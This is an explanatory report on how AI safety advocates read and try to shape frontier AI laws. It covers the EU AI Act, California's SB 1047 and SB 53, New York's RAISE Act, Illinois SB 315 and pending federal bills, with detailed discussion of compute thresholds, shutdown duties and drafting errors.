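# How AI safety communities judge binding AI laws and influence policymakers

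## The people, the laws and the terms of the debate

The AI safety community is a loose network of researchers, forum writers, nonprofits, funders and some staff at AI labs who worry that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm, such as an engineered pandemic or the loss of human control over an AI system. Members often disagree. Since about 2023, many have turned to law, reading bills, debating whether to support them and trying to get their own ideas into the text. Here, "advocate" means anyone in the network who argues publicly for or against a policy, whether or not they are a registered lobbyist.

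In 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared, OpenAI called for the licensing of powerful models, the European Union reworked its draft AI Act to cover them, and governments held the first AI safety summit in Britain. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes the change in political mood that followed. The Trump administration has opposed state AI laws, and later summits gave more attention to investment and adoption than to safety. Even so, three American states have enacted laws on the most capable models. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that can find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, and the White House briefly considered having the government review such models before release. The executive order that followed in June made the review voluntary.

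### The AI safety community

People in AI safety communities do much of their first analysis of a bill in public, on two discussion sites, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and on blogs such as Zvi Mowshowitz's *Don't Worry About the Vase*. These writers hold no official position. They go through the text clause by clause, dispute each other's interpretations, and supply arguments that other people later use in meetings with officials.

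Legal and policy institutes do slower and more technical work. Lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI study what a statute would permit or require. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which began at Oxford, publishes research on how governments could oversee AI developers. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) concentrates on outside audits. Such institutes also comment on pending bills. Nat Purser, AVERI's director of US policy, had concerns about a federal draft in June 2026 but praised the revised bill after what she described as substantial engagement with its sponsors, according to a statement in Capitol Releases, an archive of congressional press statements.

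Advocacy nonprofits campaign more openly. Americans for Responsible Innovation, led by former congressman Brad Carson, ran advertisements in Massachusetts in June 2026 to press one of the state's representatives, Lori Trahan. The Alliance for Secure AI issues statements on bills and speaks to the press. The Future of Life Institute works in the US and Europe and publishes a newsletter on the EU AI Act. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarised an open letter in which three European groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, urged EU leaders to enforce their frontier AI rules in full.

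A few large funders support most of these organisations. Coefficient Giving, known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy, distributes money mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gets most of its money from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. Grants pay for research, campaigns and schemes such as the Horizon fellowships, which place technical advisers in government offices. American tax law limits how much lobbying a charity may do, so several groups lobby through a separate "action fund".

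Staff at AI labs are the hardest group to classify, because the laws would bind their employers. Anthropic wrote a Frontier Model Transparency Framework and offered it to legislators as a model. In 2026, Illinois lawmakers addressed concerns from Anthropic and the advocacy group Secure AI in the same round of amendments to their frontier AI bill, according to the Daily Herald, a suburban Chicago newspaper. Individual researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and elsewhere sometimes take positions of their own, and some leave to do so. Miles Brundage led policy research at OpenAI before he founded AVERI.

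The groups overlap, and some members now hold official posts. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on catastrophic risk, chairs the scientific panel that advises the EU on general-purpose models. Nicolas Moës, who has led The Future Society, is the panel's vice-chair.

### Binding rules and voluntary commitments

Binding regulation has the force of law, and anyone who breaks it can face a penalty or an order. A voluntary commitment is a promise that the company can withdraw. Twenty AI companies have signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, but no authority can fine them for breaking those commitments. The agreements under which the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests new models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI are also voluntary. By contrast, a developer that violates New York's frontier AI law will face a fine of up to $1 million,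 and up to $3 million for a later violation, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

Voluntary commitments and laws often contain similar duties. CSIS compared six state bills with two voluntary documents and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and found four duties in all nine: write a safety framework, publish it, assess the model's risks, and reduce them. Much of the dispute over binding law is therefore about enforcement, specifically who may check a company's conduct against its published framework and what happens if the company didn't follow it.

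Some arrangements fall between the two. A company may refuse to sign the EU code, but the statutory duties the code spells out still apply to it. Illinois requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and comply with them, which gives a company's own policy legal force.

### How a bill becomes law

In the EU, the European Commission proposes laws. The European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, each amend the proposal, and both must adopt the same text. Negotiators from the three institutions usually settle their differences in closed meetings called trilogues. A regulation such as the AI Act then applies directly in every member state. Advocates can still influence the law after that, because the Commission has to produce guidelines and oversee codes of practice, and the legislature can amend the law. It did so with the AI Omnibus, which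 postponed part of the original timetable.

In California, a bill must pass committees and a floor vote in each house of the legislature before the governor signs or vetoes it. Two thirds of each house can override a veto, but the legislature has not done this for more than four decades, so the governor's view counts heavily. A bill's text can change late in the process. Legislators added a duty to hire outside evaluators to SB 53 in July 2025, then removed it before the final version. In New York, the governor may sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will soon amend it. This is why a law firm's note such as Alston & Bird's gives March 2026 as the start date of New York's act, which a later amendment moved to January 2027.

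Passing a law in Congress takes longer. A member introduces a bill in the House or the Senate, sometimes after publishing the text for comment as a discussion draft. A committee must normally approve the bill before the full chamber votes. Both chambers must pass identical text, most bills need 60 of 100 votes in the Senate to end debate, and the president can veto the result. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September 2026. Bills also expire at the end of each two-year Congress, and the current one ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, so they will chair the committees in the next Congress. An executive order needs no vote, but it mainly directs federal agencies and cannot by itself repeal a state law.

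### The terms of frontier AI law

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. That definition is too vague to apply in court, so legislators have looked for something they can count. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a "foundation model" as one with broad training data, general output and a wide range of possible tasks. A foundation model counts as a frontier model if its training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. This kind of limit is called a compute threshold. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP) and covers the total used in training, not the number a chip can perform per second.

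A rule of thumb gives a sense of scale. Training takes roughly six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters and 33 trillion tokens would thus need

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.3 × 10^13) ≈ 10^26 operations.

Compute is only a proxy for danger, but a developer can estimate it before the model exists. The EU's threshold for the most capable models is ten times lower, at 10^25, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. The EU calls the large-scale dangers of such models "systemic risk".

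A frontier developer is a company that trains frontier models. Illinois puts its heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, which have more than $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue.

A safety framework is a developer's written policy on how it tests for dangerous capabilities and what it does when it finds them. The Illinois act defines it as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The company names a capability in advance, such as giving a novice real help in making a biological weapon. It tests each new model for that capability and, if the model has it, applies the safeguards listed in the framework. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are the best-known examples. The Illinois act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model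 will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

An independent evaluator is an outside body that checks the developer. The term covers both organisations that test models for dangerous abilities or behaviour, such as METR and Apollo Research, which were both founded as nonprofits, and auditors, who examine whether the company followed its own rules. Because the company usually pays for these checks, independence needs a definition. In Illinois, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings.

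Blocking power is a government's legal authority to halt the development, release or use of a model. The European Commission has had a form of this power since 2 August 2026, when it gained the authority to restrict access to a model on the EU market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The term "kill switch" refers to a developer's duty to be able to shut down its own model. A law can impose this duty without giving any official the right to order a shutdown.

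Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. Suppose Congress gave developers 72 hours to report a serious incident. A state could still demand a report within 24 hours if the federal rule were a floor, but not if it were a ceiling. A document from Trahan's office described state frontier laws as "federalized" rather than preempted under her draft, but Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) pointed out that the draft did not distinguish between the two.

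Rulemaking is an agency's power to fill in or update a law's requirements without a new vote by the legislature. New York gave this power to a new office in its Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley. An agency without this power can only recommend changes and wait for the legislature to act. Advocates care about this because a definition that fits one year's models may fit badly two years later.

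### The main legal texts

Eight texts come up again and again in the community's arguments. The table gives their status on 5 December 2026.

| Legal text | Content in brief | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Rules graded by risk, with extra duties for the most capable general-purpose models | In force since August 2024; enforceable against general-purpose model providers since 2 August 2026; most high-risk rules postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
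| California SB 1047 | Safety duties for developers of very large models | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Published safety frameworks and incident reports | Signed on 29 September 2025; in effect since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar duties, plus registration with the state | Final version signed on 27 March 2026; registration open since 10 November; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
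| Illinois SB 315 | Similar duties, plus a yearly outside audit | Signed on 6 July 2026; takes effect on 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 2028 |
| Great American AI Act | Broad federal framework that would displace some state law | Discussion draft of 4 June 2026, without a bill number |
| FRONTIER Act | Federal oversight of frontier developers | Introduced in the House on 23 July 2026 and referred to two committees; not law |
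| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Prohibition of superintelligent AI and a pause on advanced development | Introduced in September 2026; not law |

The European law has been put into practice more than the others. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, lists the powers that took effect in August, from demanding documents to imposing fines, and gives the new dates for the high-risk rules. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about recent safety incidents.

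The state laws closely resemble each other. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), describe Illinois as the third state to act, after California and New York. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), considers the three laws together a de facto national standard, because developers will offer the same models everywhere. This is more a forecast of company behaviour than a statement of law. Two of the three acts have yet to take effect, and New York's registration portal opened only in November, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

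The two House texts are easy to confuse because Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, lead both. The Great American AI Act is a 269-page draft that also covers matters such as the workforce. Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes the FRONTIER Act as legislative text for one part of that draft, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill-tracking page, lists it as H.R. 9925 with six sponsors from both parties. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the superintelligence ban. In December 2026, Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* reported that Sanders was still pressing for it.

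### Who else takes part

AI safety advocates are one of several groups in the debate, and seldom the richest. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Meta and trade associations such as TechNet have fought frontier AI bills, mainly arguing that they would slow innovation and burden smaller companies. The White House has raised similar objections to state laws. A December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" laws. Not everyone on the free-market side rejects regulation outright. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), supports mandatory transparency as a starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

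Developers of open models complain that a duty to shut a model down, or to answer for what other people do with it, burdens them more than it burdens companies that run their models on their own machines. Companies such as Mistral and Meta have published model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to download and modify, and a developer cannot recall those copies. Because the copies cannot be recalled, many safety advocates conclude that testing has to come before the release.

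Other critics think the community worries about the wrong things. Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the AI Now Institute in New York prioritize the harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance and worse working conditions. They suspect that talk of future catastrophe distracts from these harms and serves the companies that build the models. The two camps can still take the same side on a particular bill. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, objected to the Great American AI Act partly because states had already done more for child safety and consumer protection. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's office, Public Knowledge, a consumer and digital rights group, backed the FRONTIER Act after its sponsors narrowed the preemption clause and left state powers in those areas alone.

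## How advocates read a bill: the example of SB 1047

Close reading means going through a bill clause by clause. For each clause, the reader finds whom it binds, predicts how that party would respond, lists the ways someone could misread or abuse the wording, and proposes an amendment. Safety advocates did this at length and in public with SB 1047, the 2024 California bill on very large AI models. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it that February. It got little attention until the spring, when many objections spread across Twitter and Substack, as Mowshowitz recounted in *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?* Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, so no court tested these interpretations.

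### One clause, step by step

In the spring of 2024, SB 1047 held the original developer of a model responsible for its derivatives, which are copies that someone has modified, usually by fine-tuning (training the model further on extra data). The bill did not say when a derivative became a new model with a new developer.

The clause made the original developer, rather than the fine-tuner, responsible for a fine-tuned model. A company could therefore avoid the law by taking somebody else's large model, training it for ten times as long as the original run, and calling the result a derivative. The original developer would be responsible for work it had not done and could not see, which is a good reason not to publish a model's weights at all.

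Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised both problems in a review that took him about four hours. He thought courts would probably reach a sensible result but wanted the legislature to fix the wording. Under his amendment, a model would stop being a derivative once someone had put more than 25% of the original compute or the original cost into changing it. He added the cost test to cover people who spent heavily on data instead of compute.

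Other readers had also noticed the gap, so the fix can't be credited to any one person. According to Jeremy Howard's *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), Wiener had announced his own 25% threshold by June. The final text uses fixed amounts instead. A fine-tune that took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million counted as a new model, and responsibility passed to whoever made it.

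The fix left a drafting error in the bill. Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* (2024), written two days before the last amendment, describes the original developer as responsible for fine-tunes that cost less than $10 million. But the final definition of a derivative includes a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning stayed within the compute limit and cost more than $10 million. Read literally, the definition no longer covers the cheap fine-tunes that worried people most. A court might have avoided this result, since a cheaply modified copy still depends on a training run above the main threshold.

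### The final text

Both houses passed the final version in late August 2024. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a model was "covered" if its training both took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. From 2027 a state agency could change the number of operations, but the dollar amounts could change only with inflation.

Many people missed what that combination implied. The two thresholds coincide when compute costs

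$100,000,000 ÷ 10^26 operations = $1 per 10^18 operations.

Below that price, any model costing over $100 million also exceeds 10^26 operations. The dollar threshold then determines which models are covered, so an agency could not cover more models by lowering the compute threshold. Mowshowitz was very confident that prices would fall that far by 2027. He explained this at length because he had heard of an informal survey in which only about a quarter of people were sure the state could not lower the $100 million threshold.

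The duties were meant to prevent "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on that scale from a model acting with little human oversight, if the conduct would be a crime for a person. The definition included "other grave harms" of comparable severity, but excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere.

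Before training a covered model, the developer had to write a safety and security protocol, publish it with redactions, and follow it. The protocol had to describe the developer's tests and safeguards, explain how the tests accounted for later modifications to the model, and set out when the developer would shut the model down. It had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company had complied. The state did not prescribe particular tests. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and keep records that would let others repeat the tests. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026 it had to hire an outside auditor every year, and it had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state attorney general.

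The general standard was "reasonable care", which courts also apply in ordinary negligence cases. It means the caution that a sensible person would use in the circumstances, and judges and juries usually decide after an accident whether someone met it. For example, a driver who speeds through a stop sign at night with her headlights off has not taken reasonable care. The bill gave courts four factors to weigh, none of them conclusive: the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks.

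Before training began, the developer also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training run and every copy of the model or its derivatives "controlled by a developer". The duty did not cover copies that other people had downloaded, as the unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* explains for open-weight models.

Employees could go to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner if they had reasonable cause to believe that the company was breaking the rules. They could also report an unreasonable risk of critical harm from a model too small to be covered, even if the company had broken no law. Companies could not retaliate, and the protection extended to contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. Companies also had to run an anonymous internal channel for complaints and send monthly updates to the person who had complained.

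A developer could be fined up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million if the compute cost $100 million. The attorney general could seek these fines only if the violation had caused death, injury or loss of property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. For a developer's other violations, the main remedy was a court order to fix the problem or stop. Auditors and cloud operators faced fines of up to $50,000 for a first violation and more for later ones, and Mowshowitz worried that some would pay the fines rather than comply.

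### Three readings

Mowshowitz quoted the bill at length, paraphrased each part and then shortened his paraphrase. The shortened version reduced the duties before training to writing reasonable safety procedures and later carrying them out, and he admitted that it lost detail. He also looked for loopholes. He pointed out that the definition of a protocol, taken alone, would let Meta file a document mocking the whole idea, as long as the document required Meta to follow it. The requirements in the next section would rule that out.

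He most liked the transparency. Outsiders would see the largest developers' safety plans and test results and could object before anything went wrong. He called SB 1047 "by far the best light-touch bill we are ever going to get". He was less happy that large fines now came only after harm or imminent danger, and he regretted the loss of a planned Frontier Model Division, because he thought the government badly needed staff who understood these systems. He could not determine what the audits would cost. His best evidence was a thinly traded prediction market that gave an 81% chance of an audit for under $500,000. One reader asked whether California could reach a Texas company with a Texas computer cluster and no Californian employees, which the guide does not answer.

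Greenblatt had read an earlier version of the bill, which contained a "limited duty exemption". A developer that tested its model and found no hazardous capability could file its reasoning with the state and avoid most of the duties. Greenblatt turned the bill into a flowchart and saw that much depended on this exemption, because he expected the next models trained with more than 10^26 operations to be harmless. He supported the bill, provided the legislature fixed the derivative clause. He also wanted to drop a rule that extended coverage to models matching the performance of a 10^26-operation model from 2024, because developers can game benchmarks. He thought the bar for hazardous capabilities was probably too low. In a list he called half-baked, he suggested counting a model as hazardous if, for example, it let fewer than 20 moderately competent people kill over a million.

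Unusually, Greenblatt's review lists the beliefs his support depended on. For example, he would have opposed the bill if he had expected legal challenges to exemptions for models as safe as GPT-4 to succeed. In June the legislature removed the exemption through amendments that went before the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, whose analysis is titled *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). Greenblatt then wrote in an added note that the change raised costs without improving safety. He was now less sure about the bill but still thought it would probably do more good than harm. He continued to list how officials and judges would assess a company's testing as an open question.

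Two days before the veto, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), which checks what people were claiming about the bill. It identifies four common errors, about how certain developers had to be of a model's safety, the meaning of perjury, the shutdown duty and the size of company affected. The article treats the focus on the largest developers as one of the bill's main features. It is less positive than Mowshowitz about the August amendments, which it says greatly weakened the bill's protective power. It mainly asks Newsom to base his decision on the actual text. It leaves open whether a jury would consider it careless to publish a dangerous model's weights, given that determined people could strip the safeguards from open models of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50.

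Brookings made its own mistake in stating that the attorney general could sue only once critical harm had happened or was imminent. The final text puts a similar condition on fines but not on suits seeking a court order, and both Mowshowitz and the unsigned summary got this right.

Most people in the debate relied on somebody else's reading. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* that he had started out sceptical, but that Mowshowitz had looked more closely and found a pretty good bill. This was risky because an accurate summary could be out of date within days. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists amended versions from 5 June, 20 June, 3 July, 19 August and 22 August.

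### Objections to the text, and the replies

The loudest objection was that the shutdown duty would put an end to open models, because nobody can recall their copies. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued this. Mowshowitz answered that the duty covered only copies the developer controlled, and that anyone who still claimed otherwise was misinformed or lying. His answer is fair for the August text but less so for the June version. As Brookings explains, the June version limited the duty to derivatives "controlled by a developer", but it also listed "a covered model" without that limit. The August amendments applied the limit to covered models too. Mowshowitz conceded that exempting copies outside the developer's control would be a drawback if an open model turned out to be dangerous.

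Howard, who works on open models at the research lab Answer.AI, found a different problem in the definitions. The June bill defined an AI model as something that generates outputs able to "influence physical or virtual environments". A base model, which has not yet been fine-tuned, only predicts missing words, so Howard concluded that the bill would not cover nearly any large model. If a court read the definition more broadly, he argued, the bill would block open release, because no developer can show that a model anyone may modify is safe. He wanted the law to cover "systems" in use, including use inside a company, but not the publication of model weights. Two days later he reported, in *The definition of 'Artificial Intelligence' in SB 1047* (2024), that the wording had come from a definition of AI systems. Andrew Ng, in *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, also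 objected to regulating the technology instead of its applications.

Mowshowitz thought the definition would work in context, and he was probably right. The final text defined "artificial intelligence" in general, and a court would be very unlikely to decide that a law about $100 million models applied to none of them. Howard's remedy is harder to judge. A law that covers only systems in use puts no duty on developers when they publish the weights, which is the last time they have control. Howard accepted that people could remove the safeguards from open software. He thought the law could define what was illegal but could not stop people from doing it.

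He had good evidence that a little training can change a model. Developers had fine-tuned Qwen 2, a Chinese model, for about 0.03% of its original training time, which changed its description of Taiwan from an inseparable part of China to a sovereign state. Under the 25% rule then proposed, Qwen's makers would have been responsible for the new behaviour. But responsibility did not mean automatic liability. According to Mowshowitz, a developer would be liable only if its own lack of reasonable care had caused or materially enabled a critical harm, and the harm would not have happened by other means. On that reading, Qwen's makers would not be liable for the Taiwan answer. A developer whose model could help someone build a weapon might have to keep the weights private, and Mowshowitz was content with that.

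Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, objected in April to the bill's burden of proof. In *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)* (2024), he argued that developers would have to guarantee, under penalty of perjury, that a general-purpose tool had no hazardous capability. He asked whether Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak would have founded Apple if they had had to guarantee that nobody would use their computers for serious crimes. Brookings replied that perjury in California requires knowingly stating something false, so an honest mistake about a model would not qualify. A later version of the bill required "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean full certainty. The August amendments removed both the perjury clause and the assurance standard. Ball had also wondered whether a phishing email against a water treatment plant would count as a hazardous use. Under the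 final text, it would have counted only if it led to mass casualties or damage on the scale of $500 million.

Ball still objected to the bill in *SB 1047 is Amended*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. He called the compliance standards murky because developers had to take reasonable care over other people's fine-tunes as well as their own models. He also predicted that the guidelines of a new Board of Frontier Models would become de facto rules. Mowshowitz replied that developers only had to "consider" official guidance. But he in effect conceded much of this objection, because he also expected courts to take such guidance into account when they decided what was reasonable, and a company's lawyers would know that.

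### Whether officials would keep to the words

The same disagreement appeared in the comments on Mowshowitz's guide. One commenter imagined Newsom seeing an AI-generated image on X, calling it a threat to democracy and telling the attorney general to shut down Grok, the model that produced it. In this scenario, the attorney general objects that the law covers only catastrophes, and Newsom asks what could be more catastrophic. Another reader answered that the bill was very specific about weapons, mass casualties and $500 million in damage. A defender of the wording was confident that the California Supreme Court or the U.S. Supreme Court would apply the law as written, and offered to bet on it.

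The critic did not expect judges to ignore the text, but he thought a friendly court could stretch the phrase "other grave harms to public safety and security" to cover misinformation. The words that follow are strong evidence against that reading, because they limit the phrase to harms comparable in severity to the others on the list. But he expected most of the damage to happen outside court, through official guidance and companies being cautious to avoid trouble. He thought the US Supreme Court would eventually stop California from enforcing the law against companies with no staff in the state, but only after the bill had chilled speech and technology.

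The critic therefore proposed a different bet, that the new board would issue guidance urging models to censor misinformation or deceptive images. Someone replied that non-binding guidance is much weaker than a judge holding a company liable. The critic noted that nobody was taking his bet, and the argument ended there.

Each side had evidence for a different question. The bill's wording is good evidence of what a judge should decide, but much weaker evidence of what an attorney general might threaten or what a nervous company would give up to avoid a lawsuit. On those points, the critic was relying on California's political record. Better drafting helps only up to a point, because a law that requires "reasonable care" leaves someone to decide what is reasonable. The best way to settle such a dispute is to look at how officials have used the law, but that isn't possible for SB 1047 because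 it never took effect.

### Reading a federal draft with an AI model

Mowshowitz's 2024 guide includes an explanation of "reasonable care" by Anthropic's model Claude, and he encouraged readers to ask a language model their own questions. In July 2026 a forum author used AI much more extensively, spending about a week going through all 269 pages of the Great American AI Act draft, section by section, with Anthropic's model Fable.

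They found careless drafting errors. One section raised the maximum fine for mail and wire fraud from $1 million to $2 million, but capped it at $1 million if the fraudster had used AI. Read literally, this meant that using AI would have halved the maximum fine. The draft also cited an executive order that the president had rescinded in January 2025. Comparing the draft with another pending House bill showed that both rewrote the same section of an existing statute, so whichever passed second would amend the wrong text.

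The author also found problems by asking how a company might exploit the wording. A developer could test one version of a model and release another, because the required reports did not identify the exact weights. He proposed registering a digital fingerprint of the tested weights and having the auditor check that it matched the released model. He planned to send a list of technical corrections to the bill sponsors' comment inbox, and he offered to brief congressional staff.

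The author credits Fable with one phrase but does not otherwise separate its findings from his own, so the exercise is poor evidence of how well a model reads law unaided. Anyone with the draft can check the fraud clause in a minute, but the finding that worried him most is harder to verify. The draft did not state what should happen if a court struck down one part, and courts normally let the rest of a law stand. If companies persuaded a court that the transparency duties were unconstitutional compelled speech, the limits on state laws could survive without the federal duties that were meant to justify them. He proposed a clause that would void all the parts if a court struck down any one of them.

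## Which developers, models and harms a law covers

A law's duties apply only to the companies and models it covers, so advocates usually check a bill's scope first. Legislators have tried four criteria for coverage: the compute used in training, the cost of that compute, the company's revenue, and its spending on research and development. Most laws combine at least two. A separate harm threshold determines which dangers a covered company must plan for.

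| Law or bill | Model trigger | Company trigger for the main duties | Harm threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | None | No fixed number |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute | None | Mass casualties, or $500 million in damage |
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million in annual revenue | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage |
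| FRONTIER Act (pending) | More than 10^26 operations | Over three years, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | As in the three state laws |

### Training compute

The American figure of 10^26 comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It required developers to report to the government on models above that threshold, or above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but CSIS found that the 10^26 threshold is still the reference point for most state bills. EU negotiators also used it as a benchmark, though they settled on a lower number.

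Advocates liked compute thresholds for several reasons. Larger training runs had generally produced more capable models, and a company knows roughly how large a run will be before it starts. A high threshold also exempts universities and most startups without officials having to judge each case. Very large runs need thousands of chips in a few data centres, which outsiders can in principle find and count. People planning international agreements relied heavily on this last point. According to a LessWrong post by backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, Plan A, a proposal for slowing AI development, assumed that governments could monitor every cluster big enough to be dangerous.

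In symbols, the usual estimate is C ≈ 6ND, where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six is made up of about two operations per parameter to process each token, and about four more to work out how the parameter should change. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has about 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

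6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

That is almost four times the EU threshold but well under half the American one. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, N counts only the active ones. The formula leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises tasks and the developer rewards good results, so a lawyer would have to add its compute separately.

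Few developers publish how much computation they use to train their models. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that three models (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) had been trained with more than 10^26 operations, and about fifteen with between 10^25 and 10^26. CSIS concluded from this that SB 53 would in practice cover only xAI and OpenAI.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has since reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. Because this comes from the company itself, it is much better evidence than an outside estimate.

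Anthropic's figure includes later stages of training, according to a clarification on Twitter that backslashN cites. SB 53, the Illinois act and the FRONTIER Act also count these stages, adding fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other substantial changes to the original run. The EU counts cumulative compute too, including compute used to generate synthetic training data. The models therefore seem to fall below the American threshold even when later training is counted. But the American definitions also include the compute of any earlier model that the developer has built on, so a series of updates could together cross the threshold.

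The American definitions leave out the compute used to train a "teacher" model whose outputs train a smaller one, a technique called distillation. They also leave out the compute a model uses when it answers, although longer reasoning can make the same model more capable.

The state laws still cover Anthropic, because a company becomes a frontier developer by training a single model above the compute threshold. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thought the statement was consistent with Mythos and Fable being above it, and guessed that several of the company's Opus models were below. If he is right, Anthropic must still publish a safety framework, but the law does not require it to publish a transparency report when it releases one of those Opus models. Anthropic publishes such reports anyway. The gap would matter if Anthropic stopped publishing them, or if a less careful company trained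 a comparable model with as little compute.

The obvious fix is to lower the threshold to 10^25. Anthropic's draft federal bill, which became public in October 2026, used that number. So does AB 1, a California bill to strengthen SB 53 that Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced on 7 December. Mowshowitz (2026) strongly endorsed AB 1 in *RTFB*, provided that its technical problems are fixed.

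David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, opposes the lower threshold. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic's draft would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. In late November he added that 10^25 FLOPs was about a hundredth of what leading models use, and that compliance costs would favour the richest laboratories, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Kaplan's figures, published days later, show that the estimate of a hundredth is wrong for most recent Claude models. The worry about costs is more serious, since computing gets cheaper and more companies will pass 10^25 each year. But a legislature can protect those companies with a revenue or spending test and still keep the compute threshold low.

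Any fixed compute threshold will also become outdated as training methods improve. Nesov guessed that methods new in 2026 let developers get about three times as much from the same compute. If so, a model that once took 3 × 10^26 operations would now take about 10^26, and the next improvement would bring it below the threshold. The California Legislature anticipated part of this problem. Its *California SB 53* (2025) includes a finding that smaller companies, or those behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them. The European Commission can act faster by designating a model below the EU's threshold.

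According to the bill text on Representative Lori Trahan's website, the FRONTIER Act requires an Under Secretary of Commerce to set thresholds that cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in algorithms. But the same section allows the official only to raise the thresholds. If better algorithms made smaller models dangerous, the official would be required to cover those models but unable to lower the thresholds to do so. The introduced text also misprints the compute threshold as "10✖26", which equals 260 operations. Nobody is likely to read it that way, but it would be easy to correct.

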